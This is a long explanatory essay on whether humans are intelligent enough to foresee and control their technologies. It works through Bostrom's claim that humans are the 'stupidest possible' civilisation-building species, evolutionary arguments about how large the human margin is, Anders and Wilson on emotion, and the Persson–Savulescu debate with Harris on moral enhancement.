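# Are humans intelligent enough to manage the technologies they build?

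## What is claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (chapter 2, page 44 of the first edition), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that humans are probably the "stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". A technological civilisation here means a society with farming, cities, science and industry, whose technology keeps growing from one generation to the next. Humans have had industry for less than three centuries, and in that time they have split the atom, edited genes and warmed the planet. Some writers conclude that a species barely intelligent enough to start such a civilisation has no reason to expect that it can foresee and control what it builds. Others think that the problem is human emotions, that institutions make up for what individual minds lack, or that more intelligence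 would not help.

### The threshold claim and the shortfall claim

People use Bostrom's remark to support two different claims. The threshold claim is that humans have roughly the least intelligence with which a species can start a technological civilisation. A species' "margin" is how far its intelligence exceeds that minimum, so the threshold claim implies that the human margin is close to zero. The shortfall claim is that humans lack the capacity to foresee and control the consequences of their most powerful technologies. In the remark, Bostrom asserts only the threshold claim, and he hedges it with "probably". His reason, roughly, is that humans filled the niche for such a species because they got there first.

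At that point in the book he was arguing that biology leaves room for people much cleverer than anyone now alive, not issuing a warning. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists some of the limits on the human brain: it runs on about 20 watts, it has to fit inside a skull, and its neurons fire at most hundreds of times a second. Such limits are good evidence that better minds are possible, but they are no evidence about the margin, because a species could be well above the minimum for a civilisation and still far below the best that physics allows.

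The shortfall claim follows from the threshold claim only if controlling a technological civilisation takes more intelligence than starting one, and more than humans can muster even when they work together. A child barely tall enough to reach a light switch can easily live with the light on, but a man barely strong enough to push a boulder over the crest of a hill may be unable to stop it on the other side. Much of the dispute is about which of these cases technology resembles more. The shortfall claim could also be true if the threshold claim were false, since control might be so hard that even a species well above the threshold would fail at it.

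Bostrom came closer to the shortfall claim a little later, in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, September 2014). He wrote that it would on balance be better if "a more competent breed of human" oversaw the arrival of machines that outthink people. This implies that more competent people would do the job better, but it leaves open whether present-day people would fail at it.

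These writers worry most about existential catastrophes, events that end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. Bostrom's colleague Sandberg (2014), in *From human extinction to super intelligence, two futurists explain*, judged the natural risks far smaller than the ones humans create, and noted that a typical mammalian species lasts a few million years. If that figure is three million, the natural risk of extinction is about one in thirty thousand per century. Among the dangers humans create, Bostrom (2014), in *Science AMA Series*, ranked nuclear war high for the next few years but expected much larger risks later from technologies that barely existed yet, such as advanced synthetic biology, nanotechnology and superintelligence. The shortfall claim is therefore partly a forecast, and the record with existing technologies can be used to judge that forecast only by extrapolation.

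### Making, managing and the capacities they draw on

Making a technology means inventing and producing it, while managing it means foreseeing its effects, preventing serious harm and correcting errors in time. Leaded petrol shows the difference. In the 1920s chemists found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and companies were soon selling it at the pump. Managing it would have meant anticipating that the exhaust would harm children's brains, or at least noticing early and stopping. Instead, lead exposure in Britain and the United States was worse by the early 1970s than it had been during the First World War. A commenter on *SRG 4*, an online reading guide to Bostrom's book, roughly estimated that the fall in lead levels between the late 1970s and the early 1990s raised American teenagers' IQ by maybe 5 points. If that is anywhere near right, the failure to manage leaded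 petrol also deprived people of some of the intelligence that managing technology requires.

Writers on the subject often fail to separate making technologies from managing them. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with the later book, called human brain power arguably the chief limit on the pace at which civilisation develops, since every invention and theory has had to come from somebody's mind. Even if brain power is the chief limit on making technologies, it may not be the chief limit on managing them. That limit might be attention, honesty, or whether anybody has the authority to stop a factory.

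General intelligence is the ability to learn, reason and solve problems across many domains. Someone who learns chess, bookkeeping and a foreign language faster than most people has more of it, and mental tests partly measure it. Carlsmith uses "intelligence" for a loose cluster of abilities that includes planning, learning, communicating and deducing. He thinks we can still rank minds by intelligence, much as we can prefer a mansion to a shack even though houses differ in many ways. *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage's (2015) review of Bostrom's book, quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who takes the more deflationary view that intelligence is just the name for being better at many mental tasks by using many good mental modules. If Hanson is right, a species could have many of the modules needed to build technologies but few of those needed to manage them, and a single verdict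 on its intelligence would hide the difference. Whether this is true of humans is partly an empirical question, and *SRG 4* suggests further research on how IQ relates to the ability to avoid catastrophic errors.

Individual capacity is what one person can foresee and do alone, and collective capacity is what a group can foresee and do with its division of labour, institutions, records and tools. Someone who looks at the sky can guess the weather a few hours ahead. A weather service with stations, satellites and computers can forecast it for several days, which none of its staff could do alone. Collective capacity depends on cumulative culture, the knowledge and technique that build up over generations beyond what any one person could invent. People rely heavily on it. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that in many places a chimpanzee would manage better than a lone human with no schooling or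 help, and he cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on people who had to cope without what their culture would have taught them.

A group can become more capable while its members stay as they are. *SRG 4* mentions better communication channels, aligned incentives, less bureaucratic failure and better ways of pooling information, and it counts writing, printing, currency and new forms of government among past improvements. According to *Superintelligence 5*, the next instalment of the same guide, collective intelligence is especially good at tasks that can be split up and done in parallel, such as searching a thousand chemicals for a useful one. Deciding whether to release that chemical is less suited to this approach. Bostrom adds that a society with greater collective intelligence is not necessarily wiser, where wisdom is "the ability to get the important things approximately right".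 Managing technologies seems to need a good deal of wisdom in this sense, and a society could get much better at building them without becoming any wiser.

### Smart enough for what

Writers who seem to agree about a threshold of intelligence often have different tasks in mind. Bostrom's threshold is the intelligence needed to start a technological civilisation. Brundage paraphrases him as saying that humans are the dumbest animals capable of "building a global community", which is a different and much later achievement. *Natural intelligence and anthropic reasoning* (2020) claims that human-type intelligence, supported by science and technology, is the minimal type capable of true observation at the cosmic scale. The astronomer Carl Sagan, in his arguments about life elsewhere, set the threshold at the ability to build and operate radio telescopes. There is no reason to expect all these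 tasks to require the same minimum intelligence.

History gives some idea of how much the tasks can differ. *Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan debate about the probability of intelligent life* (2010), a Spanish account of the biologist's dispute with Sagan, attributes rudimentary intelligence to crows, parrots, dolphins and apes but concludes that none of them could found a civilisation. By its count, humans have founded at least 20 in the last 10,000 years, from Sumer and the Indus valley to the Maya and the Inca, but only one became able to send radio signals into space and receive them. The same species founded them all, so inborn intelligence is unlikely to explain why one went so much further than the rest. Differences in culture, institutions, resources or luck are more likely explanations.

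Three tasks matter for this question. Being smart enough to farm means being able to breed plants and animals, store seed and plan a year ahead. Being smart enough to industrialise means being able to build up science and engineering until machines do most of the heavy work. Being smart enough to control what industry produces means being able to foresee what a new chemical or weapon will do to a world of several billion people, early enough to act, and then to act. Humans have farmed and industrialised, so they are smart enough for both, but this doesn't show by how much, or whether they are smart enough for the third task.

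### The time scale

The dates below are approximate, and the earliest is the least certain. The last column counts 25 years to a generation.

| Event | When | Generations ago |
|---|---|---|
| The human line splits from the chimpanzee line | 6 to 7 million years ago | about 250,000 |
| First *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 years ago | 12,000 |
| Start of farming | 12,000 years ago | 480 |
| Start of the Industrial Revolution | about 1760 | 10 or 11 |
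| First nuclear weapon | July 1945 | 3 |

*Homo sapiens* has farmed for about 4 per cent of its existence and has had nuclear weapons for less than a thirtieth of one per cent. Economic growth has sped up even more abruptly. By Bostrom's figures, a few hundred thousand years ago it took about a million years for human productive capacity to grow enough to keep another million people alive at subsistence level. By 5000 BC the same growth took two centuries. Today it takes ninety minutes, about a million times faster than in 5000 BC. Brains cannot have improved at anything like that rate, so most of the acceleration must have come from larger populations and from what people passed on to one another. This collective capacity has greatly helped humans build technologies, but it is harder to say whether it has helped as much in managing them.

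### Four positions and where they part

Four positions recur in the literature. The first is that humans are not intelligent enough. On this view, the threshold claim is true and managing a technology is harder than making it, so the shortfall claim is true as well. The second, best known from the work of the philosopher Günther Anders and the biologist E. O. Wilson, is that humans fall short in emotion and imagination rather than intelligence. The third, held by defenders of culture and institutions, is that nobody manages a technology with their brain alone, and that laws, science, and trial and error make up for the limits of individuals. The fourth is that greater intelligence would not help, because the danger comes from the situation that any technological species gets into.

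*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) makes an argument of this last kind. It argues that interstellar travel is far harder than biotechnology, so a civilisation will normally have biotechnology first. By then, medicine will have produced a large, dense and mobile population on a single planet, the conditions in which contagious microbes, engineered or natural, spread best. On this argument, every planetary civilisation can be expected to face an existential threat from them. This does not depend on how intelligent the species is, although a more intelligent one might cope better. *The Case for Technosignatures* (2022), on the search for alien technology, by contrast allows that the tendency to self-destruction may be "a particularly human failure" and that some later species on Earth might last longer.

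The positions differ first over how close to the threshold humans were, and there is only one case to judge from. *Paleontological Tests* (2007) argues against the idea of an intelligence niche for this reason. It argues that Sagan defined the functional equivalent of humans so narrowly that only one species on Earth qualifies, and that most biologists do not take a group of one seriously. The objection applies to those who expect evolution to fill such a niche on other planets. It is weaker against Bostrom, who needs only that some minimum exists, but nobody has ever seen a species that just missed the threshold or one that cleared it easily.

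They also disagree about whether managing technology is harder than making it, as the shortfall claim assumes, and about whether more intelligence would help. A commenter on *SRG 4* proposed that biological enhancement could lower existential risk by creating people smart enough to solve such problems, and another answered that smarter people can also come up with more dangerous ideas. Extra intelligence may also help little with some problems. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Brundage quotes, suggests that exponentially growing complexity could one day stall artificial intelligence research, and that human intelligence may face the same barrier. If predicting the effects of technology becomes harder in the same way, a much more intelligent species could predict them only slightly further ahead.

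The record of dangerous technologies should help decide between the positions, and each side reads it differently. Humans have survived everything they have built so far, but a selection effect weakens survival as evidence of competence. The bias arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. If a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be here to record it.

The remaining disagreement is about whether the capacity to manage technology can grow soon enough. Individual intelligence and the quality of institutions can both improve, so a shortfall today might close before it does lasting damage. But the same improvements tend to speed up the development of new technology. Bostrom conceded that the more competent humans he hoped for would also make faster progress in computer science, so the machines he wanted them to oversee would arrive sooner.

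## The argument that the first species to build a civilisation is barely able to

The threshold claim circulated on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning, for several years before Bostrom put it in a book. In *Humans are not automatically strategic*, Anna Salamon (2010) asked the forum's readers why people pursue their goals so badly. Someone who wants to be a great comedian, for example, may spend his evenings watching cartoon reruns and call it practice. She argued that people rarely ask what they are trying to achieve, how they could tell whether they had achieved it, or what has worked for others. Her most basic explanation was that humans are "only just on the cusp of general intelligence". She guessed that perhaps 5 per cent of people could see the use of such questions even after someone pointed them out, while one reader put the figure at 95 per cent or more. There was little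 evidence for either estimate. Salamon and two friends had asked five American adults what a sphere is, and three of them knew.

Another reader of Salamon's post turned her remark into an argument about the human species. The reader wrote that its smartest members became capable of general reasoning very recently in evolutionary terms, so humans are probably "roughly as stupid as it's possible to be" while still having a few people able to transform the world. Tim Tyler replied by quoting a talk in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described the first minds as being "as awkward as the first replicator". The first molecule to copy itself must have done so clumsily compared with anything alive today, but it had no competitors.

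The pseudonymous essayist Gwern connected the argument more closely to managing technology. *How minimal is our intelligence?* (Douglas Reay, 2012) reports Gwern's remark that if humanity had founded its civilisation at a lower IQ, it would now face the same problems with less intelligence to solve them. Reay similarly argued that it is no surprise that people find civilisation's problems hard, because a species that could solve them easily would probably have been able to build a civilisation earlier. Bostrom's 2014 version adds that humans are not "in any sense optimally adapted" to the niche they fill. By 2025 the claim was familiar enough for a participant in another LessWrong discussion to introduce it with "as the saying goes".

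These writers used the claim for different purposes. Salamon wanted people to train themselves in better habits, and her reader wanted a way to explain to newcomers why advanced AI deserves concern. Only Gwern's remark is about the problems a civilisation brings, so it is the natural starting point for the shortfall claim.

### Slow evolution and fast civilisation

*How intelligent are we?*, a 2018 blog post by Technically Exists, sets out the premises most clearly. Evolution raises intelligence slowly. By the post's figures, it took about 50 million years to get from rat-like brains to chimpanzee brains, and another 5 million to get to human brains. Civilisation grows far faster once a species is intelligent enough to start one. Humans went from the first farms to the present in 12,000 years, which left evolution time for only minor changes. A species living in a civilisation must therefore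 be only slightly more intelligent than it needed to be to start one.

If a bath fills slowly and an alarm rings when the water touches a sensor, anyone who runs in at the sound will find the water barely above the sensor, however deep the bath is.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates how slow evolution is. A new mutation that gives its carriers a reproductive advantage *s* has roughly a 2*s* chance of spreading to the whole population. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations, where *N* is the population size. A mutation with a 3 per cent advantage therefore has roughly a 6 per cent chance of spreading, and in a population of 500,000 it would take about 875 generations, or some 22,000 years, which is nearly twice as long as people have farmed.

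Evolution can work faster when it makes small changes to the frequency of many variants that are already common. A participant in the 2025 discussion cited a comparison of ancient and modern genomes, which suggested that selection raised intelligence by one standard deviation (15 IQ points) during the agricultural revolution. The change over the last two thousand years was less than a fifth of that. Such estimates are shaky because they apply genetic associations found in living people to people who lived very differently. If this one is right, though, farmers' intelligence kept rising after they had passed the threshold for building a civilisation, and humans are now further above it than 12,000 years of evolution at the old pace would suggest.

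The argument also requires that intelligence rose fairly smoothly, because a species whose intelligence rose in jumps could land far above the threshold. Yudkowsky thinks the rise was smooth. He sees human brains as scaled-up chimpanzee brains with a larger prefrontal cortex, and says a graph of brain size over time looks like a straight line or one that bends slightly upwards. He also considers whether a selection effect might hide a very improbable step. If many lockpickers each have five hours to open five locks, and even the easiest lock takes ten hours on average, the few who succeed will on average have spent about as long on the easy locks as on the hard ones. By the same logic, steps so improbable that few planets see them should be spread out across Earth's history, and the few million years between the first upright apes and *Homo sapiens* are too short to be one of them. He calls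 the path from chimpanzee-level intelligence to humans "apparently smooth sailing". This makes a fluke unlikely, but brain size is a crude guide to ability, and a modest change in wiring could still have caused a large jump.

The main question in the 2025 discussion was whether human intelligence had stopped rising before anyone farmed. Evolution might have reached an equilibrium in which the drawbacks of a cleverer brain cancelled out its benefits. One participant thought this would be too much of a coincidence, since intelligence would have had to stop rising at exactly the level that made civilisation possible. If it had stopped any higher, humans would have started sooner, while their intelligence was still rising. Another participant answered that farming became possible because the climate changed, not because brains did. In that case intelligence could have levelled off anywhere above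 the threshold, and the date of the first farms would not show how far above.

### How large the margin might be

The margin by which humans exceed the intelligence threshold for civilisation depends on when they passed it, as a calculation in made-up units illustrates. If the gap between chimpanzees and humans is 100 units, and the ancestors of humans gained it evenly over 6 million years, they gained one unit every 60,000 years. If humans passed the threshold 12,000 years ago and civilisation followed at once, the margin today is 12,000 ÷ 60,000 = 0.2 units. If something else delayed civilisation, and humans passed the threshold 300,000 years ago, the margin is 5 units. That is 25 times as large, but still small compared with the 100-unit gap.

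The threshold claim can therefore hold even if the dates are quite uncertain. A commenter on Salamon's post called wnewman thought that toolmaking had set humans on a slippery slope towards the present, and that nobody could date the start of the slope to within 100,000 years. In the example, 100,000 years corresponds to 1.7 units. wnewman also suspected that with slightly different luck the Chinese of about 1200, or the Mediterranean societies of about AD 1, would have started modern science and industry instead of the Atlantic traders of about 1700. A delay of 1,700 years corresponds to 0.03 units, so accidents of recorded history hardly affect the margin.

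The assumption of an even pace matters more. If half the gap opened in the last 300,000 years, a delay of that length would give a margin of 50 units instead of 5, and the threshold claim would be false.

It is also unclear whether five units would make a great difference in practice or almost none. Salamon's reader suggested that near the threshold, a slight difference in capacity may greatly change what a species can do. Similarly, adding a hand's breadth to a plank that doesn't quite reach the far bank lets everybody cross.

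### What the inference takes for granted

The calculation puts chimpanzees and humans on a single line. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* calls this the linear model of intelligence, on which all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. If civilisation instead needed several abilities, such as speech, patience and planning, and these evolved at different rates, it would have started when the last of them reached the necessary level. Even if the rest of the argument is sound, it would then show only that humans have a small margin in that last ability. They could have a large margin in the others, perhaps including those needed to manage technology.

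Some capabilities may be all-or-nothing. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an essay on the dangers of AI, gives the example of Turing-completeness, the property of a computer that can run any program given enough time and memory. A machine either has it or lacks it, and even quite simple machines have it. If general intelligence is like that, a species that has only just acquired it can in principle work out anything a cleverer species could, only more slowly. The difference in speed still matters, because a species usually has limited time to learn to manage a technology.

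The argument also assumes that nothing else held civilisation back for long. Bostrom's view that brain power is the chief limit on the pace of civilisation would support this assumption if it also held for the time before farming. Reay disagrees with the assumption because he thinks climate and diet stood in the way. He sees no reason to think that people living 100,000 years ago would have built a civilisation much sooner, even with all of today's genes for intelligence. If he is right, the date of the first cities is weak evidence about human intelligence.

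John Maxwell, another commenter on Salamon's post, objected that the environment has a substantial effect on intelligence. The average person today may therefore be well above the minimum intelligence needed to build a civilisation, even if human genes have hardly changed. The calculation counts only what evolution added, so on his view it understates how far above that minimum people are if they grew up with enough food and went to school.

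### Average people and rare inventors

Maxwell also argued that technological progress depends on a very small number of people. A lucky run of geniuses early on could have improved a dull species' technology so much that better living conditions then made everybody cleverer. If so, the intelligence threshold for building a civilisation applies to the best minds a species occasionally produces, and its average member may fall well short of it.

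The number of people would then matter as well. Perhaps five million people were alive when farming began, and about five of them would have had a one-in-a-million mind. In a population of 8 billion, about 8,000 people would. Population growth could therefore carry a species over the threshold with no change in its genes, so slow evolution would not keep the margin small.

Vladimir Nesov replied to Maxwell that geniuses cannot be totally unrepresentative, because they have the same mind design as the rest of their species. He had already pointed out that today's apes, with their present genes, would never build a technological civilisation. A species' average and its extremes tend to move together. If evolution adds 0.2 units to the average person, it adds about 0.2 to the best inventors too, so the margin is the same for both. Population growth can raise the extremes without raising the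 average, but the effect is modest. If intelligence follows a bell curve, the cleverest of 8 billion people is only about a quarter further above the average than the cleverest of five million. However, the larger population also has many more people near the top, which may matter more.

One can also argue that breakthroughs don't usually require geniuses, a view that Reay, in his index of the comments on his post, credits to a reader called JoshuaZ. Newton and Leibniz developed calculus independently, and if neither had lived, somebody else would presumably have found it before long.

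This reply makes the average person important again, but it also makes the threshold less sharp. In a simplified version of a toy model from the same discussion, the chance of a new discovery in any year is *C* × (*k* + *n*), where *C* stands for intelligence, *n* is the number of discoveries so far and *k* is a constant. Each discovery makes the next more likely, so the number of discoveries grows exponentially. A species with half the *C* still reaches any given point, but takes twice as long. If humans needed 12,000 years to get from farming to nuclear weapons, that species would need 24,000.

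The model sets no minimum intelligence for civilisation, but a species that developed very slowly would evolve in the meantime. With a hundredth of the human *C*, it would need 1.2 million years, during which evolution would add 20 units to its intelligence at the pace in the example. The threshold in this model is the point at which civilisation starts to develop faster than intelligence evolves. This is vaguer than a minimum intelligence, but it still implies that a species in a young civilisation is not far above the threshold.

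### Why managing might be harder than making

Maxwell also stated, as a general rule, that someone only just clever enough to grasp a thing probably doesn't "fully understand its ramifications". This rule would lead from the threshold claim to the shortfall claim. Many teachers would agree with it, since a student who barely passes chemistry may be able to follow a recipe for a compound without being able to predict what it will do in a river.

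To apply the rule to a species, we must assume that managing technology takes more intelligence than making it. Gwern's remark depends on the same assumption. In the example, humans with a margin of 0.2 units fall short if managing technology takes even half a unit more than starting a civilisation, while humans with a margin of 5 units fall short only if it takes over 5 units more.

The human record alone does not show that humans are barely intelligent enough to build a civilisation, because greed or tribal loyalty could produce the same failures in a much cleverer species. *Stupid Humans*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, concludes from war, hunger and the wilful denial of reality that human brilliance must lie at the "remedial end" of what is possible. But it also says that people know they are doing a bad job, which suggests that they lack something other than understanding.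 Salamon noticed a similar gap between what she knew and what she wanted. She could reason that a glass floor was safe and that ice cream was unhealthy, but this did little to change what she felt drawn to do.

Perhaps the best reason to accept the premise is that harm often comes late. A farmer who builds a bad plough finds out the same day. Ur, in what is now Iraq, grew from a trading village into what Reay calls the largest city in the world, with 65,000 inhabitants. Overgrazing and land clearance eventually turned the surrounding land to desert and filled the soil with salt, but only after the same way of life had worked very well for many centuries. *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist*, a post about artificial intelligence, argues more generally that the only way to test long-term wisdom is to let someone decide, wait years and see what happens. An engineer may get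 thousands of tries in a career, but nobody gets more than a few at decisions whose results take fifty years to appear.

A single failure to control a technology can also cause a catastrophe, whereas inventors can fail many times before they succeed. If a thousand people each have a 1 per cent chance of making a device work, at least one of them almost certainly will. A species with a 99 per cent chance of controlling each of fifty dangerous technologies has only about a 60 per cent chance of controlling them all. People who worry about advanced AI rely heavily on this argument because they expect no second chance. The argument is weaker where failures are local, since engineers can learn from a collapsed bridge.

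Managing a technology also requires controlling how everyone uses it, whereas a few good engineers can build it. If rare inventors drive progress, as the objection from outliers assumes, a species can make whatever its cleverest members invent, but its ability to manage those inventions may depend on its most careless members. Suppose one person in a million is reckless enough to cause a disaster. A hundred people with access to a weapon would probably include no such person, but a billion users of a tool would include about a thousand.

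The first nuclear reactor shows that building a technology and managing it can require different knowledge. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team stacked bricks of uranium and graphite in a rackets court at the University of Chicago. Neutrons from splitting atoms can split more atoms, and the reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron. In Fermi's pile, according to Yudkowsky, the average was 1.0006. The output doubled every two minutes, and Fermi shut the pile down after 28 minutes, or 14 doublings. The output grew this slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons come out late. With the same average but no late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second, and 14 doublings would have taken less than a second and a half.

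A team that kept adding bricks to see what happened could have built a pile with a runaway chain reaction. To control the reaction, Fermi needed to understand neutrons and to have rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs them. Managing the pile took more knowledge than building it, but the same physicists knew how to do both. They had much less control over the bomb that followed less than three years later, because governments decided how it would be used.

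There are also reasons to doubt the premise. Managing a technology can be as simple as not using it, and banning a chemical takes less ingenuity than inventing a substitute. People usually start managing a technology some time after it is invented, so they can use knowledge and instruments developed in the meantime, and institutions can do work that no individual could. The premise is probably true of some technologies but not others, and is most plausible where harm appears late, spreads worldwide and is permanent.

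### Problems that grow with ability

One reader of Reay's post, probably Richard Kennaway judging by the index of comments, gave a different version of the argument, based on the Peter Principle that organisations promote people until they reach a job they cannot do. The reader suggested that a species similarly creates problems up to the limit of its ability to deal with them, so it will always be working at the edge of what it can handle, however intelligent it is. A more intelligent species would cope better if the problems stayed the same, as they do in Gwern's remark, but it might not if they grow with ability.

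This variant doesn't depend on the threshold. A species with a margin of 50 units would build things that humans never could, and would have trouble managing those instead. Suppose, again for illustration, that managing technology starts out no harder than founding a civilisation and becomes one unit harder every century. A margin of 0.2 units then lasts 20 years, a margin of 5 units lasts 500 years and a margin of 50 units lasts 5,000. If the cleverer species also invents ten times as fast, its 50 units last only 500 years. How much time extra intelligence gives a species depends on how much it also speeds up invention. For this reason the commenter doubted that radical increases in intelligence, in people or in machines, would bring paradise.

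A species can, however, work at the edge of its ability without failing. The Peter Principle leads to failure because an organisation promotes people before it knows whether they can do the new job. A species makes the same mistake if it adopts a technology widely before the harm appears. If harm always appeared at once, a sensible species could stop at what it could handle, so this variant of the argument also depends on harm being delayed.

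Another reader objected that most of today's problems are old. City states dealt with foreign relations, war and internal security, and people overused their land long before industry. Problems that have lasted through such large changes in knowledge and power do not seem to rise and fall with human ability, and a more intelligent species might finally solve them. But a war between two city states could not have killed everyone on Earth, so the same kind of problem has become much more dangerous as people have grown more capable.

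If the variant is right, humans' trouble with their technologies is not evidence that they are close to the threshold, because a species far above it would build more powerful technologies and have just as much trouble with them.

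## The view that human emotions and imagination fall short, rather than intelligence

Decades before the threshold claim appeared on LessWrong, several writers instead blamed people's trouble with technology on their inability to feel what their tools will do strongly enough to act on it, even when they can work it out. A physicist may correctly estimate how many people a bomb will kill in a city, yet the estimate may move him less than the sight of one burned child.

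### From Anders to Wilson

In *The Outdatedness of Human Beings* (1956), the philosopher Günther Anders described a "Promethean gap" between what people can produce and what they can imagine, named after the figure in Greek myth who stole fire from the gods for humans. Unlike utopians, who could not make what they imagined, he wrote, modern people are "unable to imagine the things we make". His most extreme example was the atomic bomb. He roughly estimated that a person can kill thousands, but can picture perhaps ten of the dead and mourn at most one.

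Anders saw similar gaps between doing and feeling, and between knowledge and conscience. He corresponded with Claude Eatherly, an American airman who had taken part in the Hiroshima mission. In their published letters, *Burning Conscience* (1961), Anders urged people to stretch their imagination and feelings until they could grasp what they were doing, so he evidently thought effort could narrow the gap. He also exaggerated on purpose because he believed sober warnings had failed, so his account is better read as a hypothesis than as a measurement.

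The Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz made a related argument about killing. In *King Solomon's Ring* (1949) he described leaving two doves in a cage and returning to find that one had pecked the skin off the other's back. He thought a wolf would have stopped once its rival gave in, because animals with dangerous teeth need an inhibition against using them on their own kind, while a losing dove can normally fly away. In *On Aggression* (1963) he compared humans to a dove that has suddenly acquired a raven's beak. He argued that our ancestors evolved only weak inhibitions because they could not easily kill one another with their bare hands, and that humans then invented weapons faster than stronger inhibitions could evolve. Long-range weapons made this worse, since a man who drops a bomb doesn't hear the screams that might have stopped him. Field biologists have since found that wolves are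 less restrained than Lorenz thought, and that rival packs often kill each other's members.

The biologist E. O. Wilson gave the idea its best-known wording in September 2009, in a public conversation with James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, at Harvard's Sanders Theatre. When the moderator asked whether humanity would solve the crises of the next hundred years, Wilson answered, as Harvard Magazine reported, "Yes, if we are honest and smart", and then said the real problem was that "we have paleolithic emotions; medieval institutions; and god-like technology". This is the earliest known source of the line, and a similar one appears in his book *The Social Conquest of Earth* (2012). People who quote it usually leave out his first answer, in which he made being smart a condition of success. He also blamed institutions, not just emotions, so he only partly shares this view.

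### Why greater intelligence might add to the danger

The philosophers Persson and Savulescu defend a more explicit argument in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2013) and in their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012). Its first premise is that harming people is easier than benefiting them to the same extent. Anyone with a car could kill several people today by driving into a crowd, but few drivers will ever have the chance to save that many, because saving lives requires coming across people in danger and being able to remove the danger. Persson and Savulescu compare a human life to a house of cards, which needs nearly all its cards in place to stand, so removing a single one can bring it down.

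One of Persson and Savulescu's examples is smallpox, which killed 300 million people in the twentieth century. The World Health Organization needed a ten-year campaign in every country to eradicate it. They think that people who released a modified virus at every major airport could kill at least as many much faster. They call the most extreme case Ultimate Harm, an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible for ever. Nobody can confer an equally large benefit, because nobody can guarantee that worthwhile life will continue for ever.

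The next step in the argument is that technology widens the difference between the power to kill and the power to save. Suppose someone can kill ten people or save one. If technology multiplies both powers by a thousand, that person can kill 10,000 or save 1,000, and the difference grows from 9 lives to 9,000 even though the ratio is the same. The security expert Schneier, in *Existential Risk and the Fermi Paradox*, thinks that methods of attack also develop faster than methods of defence, which would make the ratio worse too. More people are also gaining such power. In the mid-twentieth century only a few states could destroy the world, but Persson and Savulescu expect that in this century perhaps millions of people will be able to, with biological weapons and other new technologies.

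Human morality evolved for other conditions. For most of their history, humans lived in groups where everybody knew everybody, and their tools affected only their surroundings and the near future. Persson and Savulescu think that altruism and a sense of justice are the core of morality, and that both apply mainly to members of one's own group. *Factors impacting effective altruism*, a study of biases in giving, cites a review that found a similar pattern among charity donors, who favour people nearby over people far away and present generations over future ones. Persson and Savulescu report that two in five men among the Yanomamo of the Amazon had taken part in a killing. The Yanomamo fought with clubs and arrows, so the distance that worried Lorenz can't be the main reason people kill outsiders.

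If all this is right, making people more intelligent without changing their motives adds to the danger, because science will give them better weapons sooner. Persson and Savulescu make the more limited claim that this makes scientific progress worse "in one respect". Elsewhere they speculate that technological progress has been bad on balance since weapons that could cause Ultimate Harm appeared, and will remain so until people can handle such weapons responsibly. They still don't want to stop research, partly because they hope it will find biological ways to strengthen moral motivation.

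The first premise is plausible, but even if harm is easier, it can still be rarer, because far more people try to help. Average life expectancy worldwide has more than doubled since 1900, despite two world wars. The argument therefore depends on harms too large for anyone to make up for afterwards.

This view also covers two different moral failings. A few people want to cause a disaster, while many more don't care enough to prevent one. Making the average person kinder might do little to stop those few. Indifference matters more for climate change, since people don't burn coal to cause flooding. In *An Unfit Future*, the philosopher Coyne (2018) objects that Persson and Savulescu oversimplify the ecological crisis.

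### Harris's defence of reasoning

The British bioethicist John Harris rejected nearly every step of this argument. He called the claim that harming is easier than helping "manifestly absurd", citing Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who stopped a terrorist from blowing up an airliner. He also argued that a vaccine that permanently prevents a disease may save at least as many people as the disease had killed. Persson and Savulescu agree that such rescues happen, but reply that people have the chance to kill every day and can rescue others only when those others are in danger.

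Harris's more important objection was that people improve morally mainly by reasoning. He thought that racism, for example, rests largely on false beliefs, and that education and argument had already reduced it so far that only a minority of the world's people were still virulently racist. If better thinking makes people behave better, a more intelligent species should also be more moral, and it doesn't need a separate way to improve its emotions.

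Persson and Savulescu reply that knowing what is good differs from being moved to do it. Someone can learn that racism is false and still react to strangers with fear or dislike. They suspect that such feelings often stay hidden and can break out when conditions worsen, as in Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s. Harris himself had written that people are "lamentably bad at doing what we know we should". More intelligence would not obviously help people who already know what they should do. Persson and Savulescu also suggest that this weakness may explain why morals have improved so much less than technology since the time of Confucius, the Buddha and Socrates.

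Persson and Savulescu quote an estimate that counts against them here. The psychologist Steven Pinker estimates that twentieth-century wars would have killed two billion people, instead of 100 million, if they had been as deadly as the wars of a typical tribal society. If this is roughly right, people with much the same inborn emotions became about twenty times less likely to die in war. Reasoning probably contributed to this, along with laws, trade and stronger states. Persson and Savulescu answer that weapons have become so powerful that a single outbreak of violence could now kill everyone. That may be true, but it means that human behaviour has improved too slowly, not that fixed emotions keep it from improving.

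Harris also pointed out that stupid or incompetent people with dangerous weapons are a problem, not just wicked ones. Persson and Savulescu accept this. They claim that better motives are necessary for safety, not that they are sufficient, so their argument is compatible with the shortfall claim. Humans could lack both the understanding and the motivation to manage what they build.

### Do people feel more when more is at stake?

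Anders's gap has a measurable counterpart, which psychologists and economists call insensitivity to scale, or scope. If people can't take in large numbers, they should react about as strongly to a small disaster as to one a hundred times larger.

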